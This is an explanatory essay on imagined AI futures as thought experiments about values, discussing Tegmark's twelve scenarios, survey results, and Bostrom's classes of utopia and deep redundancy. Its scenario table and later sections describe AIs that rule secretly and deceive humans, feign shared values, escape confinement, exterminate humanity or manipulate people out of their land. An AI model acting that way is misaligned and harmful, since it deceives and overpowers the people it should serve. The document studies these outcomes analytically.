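# Utopias and dystopias as thought experiments about the future with advanced AI

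## How an imagined society works as a test of values

A utopia is an imagined society far better than any that has existed, and the word often implies perfection. A dystopia is an imagined society that is deeply bad, whether or not its inhabitants think so. Novelists and reformers have written both for centuries. Philosophers, and more recently people who study artificial intelligence (AI), also use them as thought experiments. They describe a society, judge it, and try to work out from that judgement what makes any society good.

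In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines a world exactly like today's except that cancer does not exist. People there would still die, suffer and struggle. He concedes that this is hardly a utopia in the traditional sense, and he puts it at the cautious end of a range of worlds that runs to permanent bliss. He chose it because he expects everyone to accept the change without hesitation.

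With so little changed, the three steps of the method are easy to see:

1. Stipulate a world: the present one, minus cancer.
2. Judge it: better than the present one.
3. Infer from the judgement what the judge values.

Inferring values from a verdict takes the most care. Readers who agree with Karnofsky that a world without cancer would be better learn at least that they do not think the courage of patients, or the science the disease prompts, makes up for the deaths. This finding is modest, but it bears on a school of thought Karnofsky mentions, which holds that people who solve their problems lose the conflict and complexity that give life meaning, and end up no better off. Anyone who believes this about problems in general but still prefers the world without cancer has to say which problems are worth keeping.

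Cancer hurts, kills people early, bereaves families and costs a great deal of money, and a verdict on all of these together does not settle which of them counted. To find out, the reader can change the stipulation so that cancer remains but causes no pain, or so that it kills nobody under ninety. If she would still give up a lot to be rid of a painless disease that kills at forty, then early death matters to her apart from suffering. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026), a methods paper for researchers who study how people use computers, calls the feature that changes between versions the experimental variable. It lists this variable as a standard component of a thought experiment, along with the claim under test, the imagined situation and the conclusion.

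The Palgrave Encyclopedia of the Possible's *Thought Experiments* describes a thought experiment in three steps: set up a scenario, "see" what happens in it, and draw conclusions. In physics the second step is a prediction, but with an imagined society it is mostly an evaluation. In *Thought Experiments*, the philosopher Rachel Cooper (2005) doubts that anyone can separate the evaluating from the imagining. She points out that someone who imagines a small boy setting fire to a cat pictures a cruel boy torturing a cat from the start, rather than forming a neutral image, classifying it as torture, and then disapproving. Similarly, a writer who calls an imagined population "serene" rather than "sedated" has already done part of the reader's judging.

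Thomas More coined "utopia" in 1516 as the title of a Latin book about a fictional island. The word comes from the Greek for "no place", but English speakers pronounce it exactly like "eutopia", "good place", and More drew attention to the resemblance. Readers still disagree about his intent. Some utopian socialists took the island for a workable plan, while other readers see a satire on the England of his day. "Dystopia", "bad place", followed in 1868, and dystopias have been more popular than utopias in fiction since the 1950s, largely through the influence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

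### Forecasts, scenarios and proposals

A forecast fails if what it predicts does not happen. One example is *AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Late in 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted him as saying that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI, seemed set for 2027 after all. Karnofsky's world without cancer is not a prediction, so no event in 2027 could refute it.

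Unlike a forecast, a planning scenario need not describe what anyone expects. A ministry or company imagines several futures to see whether its plans would work in each. Likelihood still matters in planning, because preparing for absurd contingencies wastes money, but it does not matter in a thought experiment. Ajmani and colleagues contrast design research, where people sort futures into the possible, plausible, probable and preferable, with thought experiments, where people choose whatever situation captures the relevant dimensions, however unlikely. They add that once the hypothetical is set up, world-building stops and only deduction follows. That seems too strict for imagined societies, because a reader cannot judge a whole society from one premise. She also needs some idea of what different people do all day, and the author has to keep supplying it.

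Someone who makes a political proposal asks people to create a society. The proposal fails if nobody can carry it out, if the drawbacks of the transition outweigh the benefits of the result, or if the people who would have to live there refuse. The Long and Short's *Dream states* attributes utopias' bad reputation to the assumption that their writers intend them as blueprints, which is only one way to write or read them. Readers can take More's *Utopia* as either a plan or a thought experiment.

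The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes two general ways a thought experiment can fail: its set-up may be faulty, or its conclusion may not follow from the set-up. Cooper gives a more detailed account of set-ups, in which a thought experimenter changes one part of her picture of the world, works out every relevant consequence, and tries to end with a consistent model. Someone daydreaming about being prime minister can lengthen the university vacations by decree, but in a thought experiment she must also accept shorter courses, longer degrees and more funding per student.

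She can then fail in two ways. She may be unable to answer the "what if" questions. Cooper's example is Bernard Williams's case of people who split like amoebas. If they split down the middle, each half would have one leg and fall over, and no one knows enough about such creatures to say what would happen instead. She may also misjudge consistency. An ancient argument concluded that space must be infinite, because a spear thrown at its edge would lead to absurdity. Whoever devised it overlooked that a surface can be finite and have no edge, like that of a sphere.

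By this standard, even Karnofsky's world is not exactly like the present one. Cancer wards would be empty, the population would be older, pension funds would run short, and more people would die of heart disease and dementia. Cooper lets the experimenter ignore consequences that do not bear on her question, just as Einstein could ignore that his shoes would burn up when he imagined running alongside a beam of light. The pension shortfall does not affect whether cancer is bad, but it does affect how much better the world would be without it. Such consequences are harder to ignore when the imagined changes are bigger, and some stipulations may be incompatible. For example, a society in which everyone starts life with equal prospects sounds attractive, and so does one in which parents may do whatever they like for their own children, but it is far from clear that one society could be both.

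Cooper imagines a torturer pulling out a prisoner's fingernails one by one. The prisoner can stop it by pressing a button that sets off a nuclear explosion and kills everyone. Many people would press it, but Cooper's question is what an ideally calm, good and rational person would do. Similarly, a reader's first reaction to an imagined society is evidence about her values, but tiredness, unfamiliarity or a loaded phrase can make that evidence unreliable.

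A judgment about an imagined society deserves little weight if it reverses when the same society is described differently, so one way to check the judgment is to retell the story. In a famous argument by Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she is shown a red tomato, she seems to learn something new, and Jackson concludes that physical facts cannot be all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents Daniel Dennett's version, in which the experimenters show Mary a bright blue banana and she spots the trick at once, because she already knows what seeing yellow would do to her. Both versions assume that Mary knows every physical fact about colour, but they lead readers towards opposite conclusions.

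An imagined society tests the values of the person judging it. Ajmani and colleagues insist that a thought experiment cannot replace an interview study, because learning what other people think of a future requires asking them.

### Four uses and their different demands

People put imagined societies to four uses, and a scenario that serves one of them well may be no good for another.

The most obvious use of an imagined society is to find out what one values. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) describes a "solved world" in which AI has gone well and technology can do everything people once had to do for themselves. He calls the idea "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", which creates extreme conditions so that the basic constituents of human values show up. In press remarks quoted in *Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, on the economist Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*,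 he said that he had smashed values into one another to study their composition. A scenario used this way has to be consistent and strange enough to strain ordinary commitments, but it does not have to be achievable. The author also has to explain what the scenario shows about values. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in his review *Deep Utopia*, fairly complains that Bostrom introduces the accelerator in his opening pages and never returns to it, so readers do not learn how particular discussions contribute to the study of values.

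Separating values that occur together today requires a different sort of scenario, modeled on Judith Thomson's violinist from the abortion debate. Music lovers kidnap you and connect your body to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he stays connected for nine months. He is innocent and has a right to life, yet most readers judge that you may disconnect him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scenario is effective because Thomson distinguishes a right to life from a right to whatever one needs to stay alive, which people had been treating as the same.

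For most people, a job provides company, a routine and a sense of being needed as well as an income. An imagined society that pays everyone the income but abolishes the job lets readers ask what they would miss. For this purpose, the author should change one thing and keep the rest the same. A rich, believable world makes a poor test because too much differs at once. The test also fails if the author assumes the answer, for example by stipulating that people without jobs are miserable and then concluding that work is valuable.

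A third use is to show what is at stake. Karnofsky argues that people should care about preventing the worst catastrophes far more than the harm to direct victims would justify, because a glorious future is possible and losing it would be "a special kind of tragedy". Such a loss is usually called an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second part of that definition is empty without some view of what the potential is, and imagined good futures supply one. An imagined future needs little detail for this purpose, but it matters a great deal whether such a future is possible, because there is far less to lose if no society could ever be much better than the present one.

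Karnofsky's position is also weakest here. He says he cannot describe a satisfying utopia and calls his confidence in one a "faith in the unseen", though he thinks the faith is rational. He argues against reading too much into this failure, because a future may be hard to describe attractively for reasons unrelated to whether it would be good. The argument removes a reason for doubt, but it does not by itself give a doubter a reason to share his confidence.

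Finally, people use an imagined society to set a direction. Bostrom thinks that civilisation is approaching consequential choices about "what kind of future we want", and that it had better think about them beforehand. A scenario has to meet more conditions for this use than for any other. It has to be reachable from the present, the steps on the way have to be tolerable, and the author should explain what happens to people who don't want to go, or if everyone stops halfway. Karnofsky would not use a utopia to set a direction. He expects the world to improve through slow trial and error and many individual decisions, which he considers much better than dreaming up ideal societies and arguing about them. The philosopher William MacAskill would aim first at an intermediate state, which he calls viatopia.

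These demands explain why some common objections fail. A critic might reject a thought experiment about idleness because no economy could support it, but nobody proposed building that society. An enthusiast makes the opposite mistake by adopting as a goal a scenario that was built to isolate one value.

### What advanced AI changes

Plato, in the *Republic*, sorts the citizens of his ideal city into classes and tries to prevent both great wealth and poverty. More's islanders live communally and do manual labour, and The MIT Press Reader's *Writing the Future With Utopias* compares their way of life to that of monks. Plato and More both assumed that goods were limited and that somebody had to do the work, so they asked how to divide the goods and the work.

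Utopias about advanced AI drop these assumptions. Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and the world becomes what he calls *post-instrumental*, meaning that no human effort is needed for any practical purpose. Human nature also becomes "fully malleable". An author can therefore vary scarcity, work and the character of the inhabitants.

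Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every domain. A system that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at common sense does not qualify, and there is no agreed test for when a system does. *Technological maturity* means that nearly every physically possible technology is available. Many writers expect superintelligence to make this achievable far sooner than human researchers could. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work before 2028. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this is unlikely because the evidence behind the new estimate concerns the automation of AI research and does not establish whether that automation will lead to superintelligence.

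The assumption of technological maturity removes practical objections to an imagined society, but it makes the "what if" questions much harder to answer. A reader who dislikes an idle society because the harvest would rot has to reconsider once machines bring in the harvest, and any dislike that remains is about value. But people predict how a society would behave from their mostly tacit knowledge of human beings, such as that they get bored and envy their neighbours. If the inhabitants can edit out boredom and envy, that knowledge may no longer apply, and the scenario starts to resemble Williams's amoeba people.

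An imagined society is harder to judge if its designers can also shape the minds of its inhabitants. The designers could make the inhabitants approve of it, so that approval would be little evidence that the society is good. Readers' judgments have the opposite weakness, because their tastes have not been altered to suit the society and they would never have to live in it.

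## Tegmark's twelve scenarios, which change one feature at a time

Varying one feature at a time is easier with a ready-made set of societies to compare. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve societies that might follow the race to build human-level AI. He asks readers to note first whether they want superintelligence at all, whether humans or machines should be in control, and five similar preferences. After reading about the societies, they check whether they have changed their minds. Tegmark admits that his list of societies is incomplete and often lacks detail, but he tried to include all the central hopes and fears in the literature.

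Some of the scenarios include cyborgs, who are people with technologically enhanced bodies, and uploads, which are human minds running as software.

| Scenario | Does superintelligence exist? | Who is in control | What happens to humans | Flaw Tegmark finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, many | The AIs, whose only rule protects private property | They live alongside AIs, cyborgs and uploads, or in human-only zones | Preventable suffering continues, and the peace may not last |
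| Benevolent dictator | Yes, one | The AI, openly | They live in luxury under strict rules and constant surveillance | They cannot shape their society, and many find life meaningless |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Humans | They get goods almost free, and a basic income | Intelligent robots work as slaves, and superintelligence may still emerge |
| Gatekeeper | Yes, one | Humans, except that the AI stops them building another superintelligence | They run their own affairs | Technology stalls for good, and the AI would not prevent suffering or extinction |
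| Protector god | Yes, one | The AI, in secret | They feel in charge of their own lives | To stay hidden, the AI permits some suffering and holds back technology |
| Enslaved god | Yes, confined | Whoever controls the AI | Anything from a world without disease to brutal repression | The AI may escape or suffer, and its controllers' goals may turn bad |
| Conquerors | Yes | AI | AI kills them all | The AI's goals may be banal, such as making paper clips |
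| Descendants | Yes | AI | They die out contentedly and leave robot children behind | The robots may only pretend to share human values |
| Zookeeper | Yes, one | The AI | Some survive and feel like zoo animals | The zoo serves the keeper, so human lives are poorer than they could be |
| 1984 | No | A human bureaucracy | They live in a permanent surveillance state | They lose the benefits of superintelligence, and dissenters must keep silent |
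| Reversion | No longer: an AI engineers the change and perishes | Humans | About 100 million survivors farm with early medieval technology | In the end they redevelop technology or die out |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | They wipe themselves out | It can happen by accident, though almost nobody wants it |

### What a preference within a pair reveals

The libertarian and egalitarian utopias differ mainly in property. Tegmark takes the egalitarian one from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003). It has no patents or copyright, robots build whatever people ask for from shared designs, and each person's monthly income limits how much they can claim. In the libertarian utopia, most human landowners in the zones they share with machines have sold a little land to the AIs in return for a permanent income. Few people in either society need to work, but only the egalitarian one guarantees an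 income to someone who owned nothing when the machines arrived. A reader who prefers it for this reason thinks that a decent life should not depend on what a person owned.

But superintelligence exists only in the libertarian utopia, so a reader might choose the egalitarian one because superintelligence frightens her, or the libertarian one because machines have rights there. To compare only the property systems, one could add superintelligent AIs to the egalitarian society, but somebody would then have to stop them from taking all the land. An AI strong enough to do that would look a lot like the benevolent dictator, so some features cannot be changed without changing others.

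The benevolent dictator and the protector god both try to make people happy, but they differ in whether people know about the AI. The protector god works through small interventions that look like luck. Tegmark suggests that it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke if it had existed in the 1930s. Readers who prefer the protector god care about feeling in control, even if the feeling is false, while those who prefer the dictator would rather know the truth. Anyone who insists on actually being in control should reject both.

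But the protector god must let some preventable harm happen to stay hidden. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who could have warned more convoys about German submarines but held back so as not to reveal that they had broken the code. A reader may therefore prefer the dictator because it provides better medicine. It would be hard to give the protector god the same medicine, because people would notice if every disease vanished. It is easier to imagine a dictator that rules openly but withholds the same cures. A reader who still prefers that dictator has some reason other than health.

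Humanity ends in both the conquerors and descendants scenarios, but in different ways. The conquerors kill everyone. In the descendants scenario, every human gets an adorable robot child, a global one-child policy gradually phases people out, and the last generations feel like the luckiest in history. Tegmark points out that the two scenarios may hardly differ over the following billions of years. A reader who finds the descendants scenario far more acceptable cares about how the last people live and die, while one who finds both about equally terrible cares more about humanity's survival.

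This comparison, too, changes a second feature, which is what the AIs do afterwards. Many readers will assume that the robot children carry on something worthwhile and that the conquerors make something worthless, such as paper clips. Stipulating that the same civilisation follows in both cases removes this difference.

The cleanest comparison is between the egalitarian utopia with and without the gatekeeper, which Tegmark proposes because he worries that this society will drift towards superintelligence. Nothing else about the society changes, so a reader who would add the gatekeeper values humans staying in charge more than whatever a later superintelligence might make possible, such as settling other solar systems. If she rejects it, she may be objecting to its methods, since the gatekeeper might erase researchers' memories.

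### The benevolent dictator in detail

The dictator aims to work out what a utopia would be for creatures with evolved human preferences, and then to create it. Its makers gave it a subtler definition of flourishing than the happiness people report, which it could have maximised by putting everyone on a morphine drip. It divides the Earth into sectors so that people with similar tastes can live together.

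There are sectors for knowledge, art, pleasure, wildlife, computer games and virtual reality, and one for each of many religions. In the traditional sector, people live off the land without fear of famine. In the knowledge sector, residents may ask the AI to withhold a discovery so that they can make it themselves. Travel between sectors is quick, and all children learn that they are free to leave the sector they were born in.

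Universal rules forbid harming other people, making weapons and trying to create a rival superintelligence. The AI also limits population growth. Each sector can add local rules, but only the AI may punish offenders, because a human who punished another would be harming them. Everybody has a bracelet or implant that lets the AI watch, punish, sedate or execute them.

One of Tegmark's own examples casts doubt on his conclusion that anyone who suffers in this world does so by choice. Two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison, and the AI lets them choose between going to prison and leaving forever. If they leave, they lose every friend who stays behind, and a right to leave protects people much less when using it separates them from everyone they love.

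The inhabitants have several complaints, and they point to different values:

- Gun enthusiasts resent the weapons ban, some scientists want to build their own superintelligence, and some groups want more children. The AI could satisfy each of them by dropping a rule, at some risk or cost to everyone else.
- Many people are outraged by what goes on in other sectors, fear that their children will move there, and want to impose their own morality everywhere. No world with sectors could satisfy them, whoever ruled it.
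- Others want humans to shape their own society. No change in the rules would help, because they object to having a ruler.
- Many find their lives pleasant but pointless. They can climb rocks or rediscover physics, but they know that the AI has already done the science and would give them anything they asked for.

The last complaint would also apply under a freely elected government with an equally capable and generous AI, so it is not really about dictatorship. A reader who dislikes the scenario for this reason has learned more about her attitude to abundance than about her attitude to being ruled.

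Those who want self-government keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. A visitor who asked people what they thought of the regime would therefore hear more approval than people actually felt. Tegmark can stipulate that most people think the regime is good, but in a real society of this kind, only the AI could know whether they did.

### Whether the libertarian utopia would last

Tegmark doubts that the libertarian utopia would be stable. Several superintelligences share power at the start, and he asks why they should stay in balance for millennia when they could merge or the smartest could take over. They can also do all human work better and more cheaply, so they have no obvious reason to respect human property. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects machines to respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that humans are prone to gratitude and yet use birth control,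 which limits the spread of the DNA that created them.

A better argument for stability than gratitude is that the AIs need property rules to keep the peace among themselves, and an AI that robbed humans would show its rivals that it breaks agreements. This protects humans only as long as the AIs cannot agree to exclude humans from those rules. Human societies have often respected property among their own members while seizing land from outsiders.

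Even if the AIs never stole anything, humans without enhancements could lose their property by selling it. Land would be the only thing they owned that the AIs wanted. Some would sell a plot to save a sick child, and superhumanly persuasive AIs could find an offer that almost anyone else would accept. Humans would have little to trade if they wanted the land back. If they sold 1% of their remaining land every decade, they would own about 37% of their original land after 1,000 years and about 5% after 3,000 years.

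The human-only zones forbid sales to non-humans, but the AIs could encourage political campaigns to lift the ban, and only one would have to succeed. Tegmark adds that even without any interference, birth rates among educated and well-entertained people might fall so far that humans die out within a few millennia.

People who sold their land would not have to be poor, because the AIs promise them and their descendants a permanent income. But the AIs that owe the money also enforce the contract. If the payments stopped, people who had sold everything would no longer have land to live on. The human independence that some readers may like about this utopia might therefore not last.

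### Asking people which future they want

Tegmark found no consensus about the scenarios among his friends and colleagues, and those who liked one tended to be bothered by some part of it. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank he co-founded, then invited the public to take an online survey. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers from the first 14,866 people. Respondents could say whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred.

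If the institute had drawn the respondents at random, chance would rarely have shifted any percentage by more than about 0.8 points. But they chose to take part, on a website that promoted the book, and a large number of respondents does not correct for that. For example, if a fifth of the public favours the egalitarian utopia and these people are twice as likely as others to respond, that scenario would get a third of the votes, however many people answered.

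A survey like this can be useful for showing that a scenario such as the descendants has some supporters, and for suggesting questions for a better study. It cannot show how many people in any country, let alone the world, want a given future.

The survey page refers people who want a quick description of the scenarios to *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), which reproduces Tegmark's summaries of a sentence or two each. The summary of the benevolent dictator scenario mentions strict rules and adds that most people view the AI's rule as a good thing, but it omits the executions and the boredom. Someone who read only this summary was judging a different society from someone who had read the chapter. Names like "utopia", "dictator" and "1984" also influence people's judgment before they have considered anything else.

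In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. These figures need some caution because the institute campaigns on AI risk and its summary does not explain how it recruited the respondents.

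The poll was about how fast and on what conditions to build AI, not what kind of society people wanted afterwards. The 64% combines people who would wait with people who would never go ahead. The Future of Life Institute reports the two groups separately for "expert-level" AI: 40% would wait for proof of safety and control, and 17% would never allow it. Those who would wait might be content with an enslaved god, which is controllable by definition, but they might equally object once they heard who controlled it.

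To find out which futures people want, a pollster could show a random sample two neutrally named societies that differ in only one feature. Tegmark's pairs of scenarios would be a good starting point once somebody had edited them to remove any other differences.

### What the menu leaves out

None of the twelve scenarios has humanity wait for proof that advanced AI is safe. Tegmark introduces the 1984 scenario for readers who would rather keep technology as it is. He makes the strong claim that only a global totalitarian state could enforce a broad halt, arguing that any country that defected would gain enough wealth and power to take over. An obvious thirteenth scenario would be a treaty that restricted only the most dangerous AI research, with inspections but without surveillance of everyone. Whether that is possible depends on how much monitoring the treaty would need.

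Tegmark also argues that a world without superintelligence would be dangerous. He thinks it highly unlikely that the annual probability of an accidental nuclear war is as low as one in a thousand. At that rate, the probability of at least one such war in 10,000 years would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, and Tegmark notes that most scientists expect some people to survive a nuclear war. The calculation is a good reason to reduce the risk, but it does not show that a world without superintelligence must destroy itself.

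Few of the scenarios are mixed futures either, although some contain parts of others. In the benevolent dictator scenario, Earth has a Libertarian Sector without local rules and a traditional sector that offers a comfortable version of the reversion scenario. The enslaved god scenario covers a range of futures, because the AI's controllers could abolish disease or use other people as gladiators. A vote for it therefore means little until the voter knows who the controllers are.

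Tegmark discusses how his scenarios could change over time. The egalitarian utopia may turn into a world with superintelligence, and the enslaved god may escape. But a person who picks one scenario from a list cannot express a view about such changes. *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that people would at first give up some control voluntarily, and that the loss would then suddenly become permanent and coercive. A majority might vote for each early step even though hardly anyone would have voted for the result.

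The short summaries don't mention whether the AIs are conscious, though this matters a great deal to Tegmark. He discusses whether a confined superintelligence would suffer, and whether its makers could prevent this by building it without consciousness or by giving it a virtual world to enjoy. He also thinks the worst outcome might be a universe full of unconscious machines, with nobody left to experience anything. That could reverse the order of two scenarios, making gentle robot children who feel nothing a worse outcome than conquerors with rich inner lives, because the conquerors could at least enjoy the universe they took over.

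## Bostrom's kinds of utopia, from good government to malleable minds

In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, many people find their lives pleasant but pointless, and Bostrom takes up this complaint in *Deep Utopia*. The book is a week of fictional lectures by an older version of Bostrom, and a dean stops the last one before the lecturer can reveal the meaning of life. Hammerton, who reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, notes that Bostrom tries out ideas and hedges on several key questions instead of defending a thesis. But Bostrom's classification of utopias and his answers to the complaint are fairly definite.

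### Five utopias

Bostrom sorts utopias by how many limits on human life they remove. In *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, Smith lists five kinds, from mildest to most radical.

In a utopia of governance and culture, people live under excellent laws and customs, which might be feminist, Marxist or something else. No one is oppressed or treated unfairly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander points out that people in such utopias still fall ill and die, though they all get good free health care. Their new difficulty is that political change can no longer help them, so someone with an incurable disease has no unjust official to blame or reform to campaign for.

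A post-scarcity utopia has plenty of everything, so hunger and poverty disappear, but people still have to work to turn its resources into goods. Medieval peasants dreamed of such a place, the Land of Cockaigne. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* describes a version with walls of sausages and a sky that rains cheese. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom says that people with full fridges and free weekends now almost have the opposite problem of boredom, lethargy or a lack of purpose.

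If abundance lets everyone afford a large family, the population may grow until each person's share is small again. According to Smith, Bostrom concludes that population control has to extend across national borders. Settling other planets would only postpone the problem. Even if settlers travelled at the speed of light, the volume of space they could reach would grow only eightfold between the 1,000th and the 2,000th year of their expansion, while a population that doubled every century would grow about a thousandfold. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* complains that Bostrom raises this threat but says too little for readers to judge how painful the trade-offs would be.

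In a post-work utopia, machines do everything employers used to pay people for, and do it better, faster and more cheaply. This ends drudgery and dependence on an employer, but it creates the problem of *shallow redundancy*, in which humans have no jobs. The boundary with the previous utopia is not firm. The Economist's review *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, for example, uses "post-scarcity" for a world in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost.

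A post-instrumental utopia removes the need for human effort outside the economy as well. Smith observes that Bill Gates does not need a job but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In this utopia he would not need to do either. The new problem is *deep redundancy*, in which people lack a practical reason to do almost anything, including most of what they do in their free time. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that practical necessities work like an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. He wonders whether anything would still give shape to human lives without those necessities.

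A plastic utopia removes the last limit, human nature. Its inhabitants have what Bostrom calls *autopotency*, the ability to modify their own bodies and mental states directly, so they can abolish boredom, misery and forgetfulness. Bostrom also wants to abolish pain, but people born without it often injure themselves. Bayesian Investor quotes his solution, an invisible layer of sensors on the skin that would make the muscles pull a hand off a hot plate without causing pain. The new problem is that inhabitants can no longer decide how to live by asking what suits creatures like them, because they can choose what kind of creature to be. Some might choose to be what Bostrom calls "pleasure blobs", passive minds in permanent artificial contentment.

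### Losing jobs and losing reasons for leisure

Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a relatively superficial problem. Children and pensioners have no jobs, yet hardly anyone regards childhood or retirement as a social failure. If everyone received income from capital and land, adults of all ages could live similarly. They would need a different upbringing, though, and Bostrom wants schools to prepare people for enjoyment and appreciation rather than usefulness. Hammerton finds this part of the book especially persuasive, partly because Bostrom backs it with historical examples of leisure cultures.

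In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. By Bostrom's rough estimate, people work perhaps 25% less than in 1930. They spent most of the gain on consumption, much of it to keep up with one another. If one billionaire has a 200-metre yacht and another builds a 210-metre one, the first needs a new yacht to keep up, and no amount of economic growth can give both of them the biggest. Such desires would survive automation, but Bostrom doubts they would keep people in work, since nobody would hire a human to build a yacht that a machine could build better.

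A few jobs might survive because customers care who does them. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom gives the examples of priests, prostitutes and politicians. The writer Calum Chace objects in his review of Bostrom's book that conscious machines could take these jobs too if customers only want somebody conscious. His objection doesn't apply to customers who insist on a human being.

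Deep redundancy is harder to accept because it undermines the usual advice to the unemployed to find a hobby. Many hobbies are partly practical. Gardeners want the garden to look good, and shoppers want clothes that suit them. An AI that knew a shopper's taste better than she did could choose a coat for her, and she would have to decide whether she had enjoyed the shopping itself or only having the right coat.

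Even learning could become unnecessary, because an AI could edit the brain to add knowledge and skills without any study. This would be extremely difficult. Bostrom explained to Bi that the AI would have to read millions, billions or trillions of synapses, interpret what they encode, and change them without damaging existing knowledge or altering the personality too much. He thinks it would take a mature superintelligence, and that until then the best ways to change one's own mind are traditional ones such as reading and talking. Learning would therefore lose its practical point much later than most paid work, and only once technology had made human minds quite malleable.

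Parenting is the most uncomfortable case. Bostrom imagines a robot that is better than any human at changing nappies, teaching and comforting, and he concludes that parents who insisted on "DIY parenting" might be slightly harming their child. But in his conversation with Bi, he argues that continuing the existing relationship between parent and child has some value that would be lost even with an indistinguishable substitute. If a robot replaced a father one night and the child never noticed, someone who cares about truth in relationships could still think the child had lost something. This is a reason to continue the relationship, but it gives the father no reason to change the nappies himself.

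### Exercise in each utopia

Imagine a woman who runs three mornings a week to stay healthy, look good, and have the stamina for her job as a nurse. She also enjoys the run and the calm afterwards, and a friend waits for her at the park gate.

Good government gives her cleaner air, safer streets and shorter shifts, and abundance gives her free shoes and a physiotherapist. These make running easier without changing her reasons for it. In the post-work utopia, robots do the nursing, so she loses one reason to run, but she has all day to do it.

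In the post-instrumental utopia, tiny robots condition her body while she sleeps, or she takes a pill, and she is as fit and good-looking as running could ever have made her. She no longer needs to run for her health, but she can still run for the pleasure, the calm and her friend's company. If she gives up running and does not miss it, then she ran mostly for its effect on her body.

In the plastic utopia, a second pill gives her the same pleasure and calm, and could even give her the pride of having finished a marathon. Her remaining reasons to run are all about running itself rather than its effects. She may think that moving fast under her own power is a good way to spend a morning. She may want to finish a marathon herself, which no pill can do for her. Her friend may want her company on the path, or she may run a certain race every spring because her father used to.

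Readers can ask themselves whether they would still run if they had both pills. Those who say yes have some reason to doubt their answer, because they grew up admiring discipline in a world that rewarded it, and they may still admire it even when they no longer think about the reward. For those who say no, the next question is how much else in their lives they would give up for a pill.

### Bostrom's answers, from pleasure to other people

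Bostrom responds to deep redundancy with "five rings of defence". He starts from an empty life and adds one kind of value after another, so a reader who rejects one can move on to the next. He leaves out the end of disease, poverty and other suffering, although he thinks this alone might justify a utopia.

Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he told Clearer Thinking is intellectually uninteresting but might be the most important single thing. He suspects that people who look down on pleasure would change their minds if they tried the kinds that mature technology could provide. They might, but someone feeling overwhelming pleasure is a poor judge of whether pleasure is enough.

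Next he adds *experience texture*, meaning that the pleasure has rich content. A person might delight in a beautiful object, a truth she has understood, or somebody else's goodness. Bostrom compares this to traditional ideas of heaven as the joyful contemplation of God. Technology could greatly improve people's ability to appreciate such things. Alexander imagines a reader as refined as the literary critic Harold Bloom, and then a being who enjoys art as far beyond Shakespeare's as Shakespeare's is beyond a tree frog.

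The third kind of value, unlike the first two, requires the person to do something. It is *autotelic* activity, which people find worthwhile in itself whether or not it is useful. Bostrom's suggestions include birdwatching, building sandcastles and witty conversation. The nurse who still runs because she likes running is another example.

For people who want something to aim at, Bostrom proposes artificial purposes. A golfer adopts the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into 18 holes, and using only a club is part of the goal. If she carried the ball to each hole, she would not be playing golf. People in a utopia could likewise adopt goals that exclude help from AI. People already rule out easier methods in some of their pursuits. As Alexander says, a helicopter can take people to the top of Everest, and climbers don't think this makes climbing pointless.

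But Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she will lift in two years, the contest would go to whichever of a few genetically gifted people followed the perfect programme most closely. One of them might lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would win. His argument is strong against sport as a contest with an uncertain result, but weaker when a lifter wants to know what it is like to lift the weight. Organisers could also restore some uncertainty by banning the forecasts or handing out bodies at random.

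The last ring of defence is *sociocultural entanglement*, which gives people purposes that they did not simply make up for themselves. Bostrom's simplest case has two people, A and B:

1. B cares about A and wants A to get what A wants.
2. A wants B to climb a mountain without help.
3. Only B can climb it without help, so B has a real reason to do so.

No AI can do this for B, because a robot on the summit would not satisfy A. Alexander finds the arrangement gimmicky, and Bostrom calls it "a bit hokey". It is especially fragile in a plastic utopia, where A could delete the wish at any time and would be keeping it only so that B could make an enormous effort to fulfill it.

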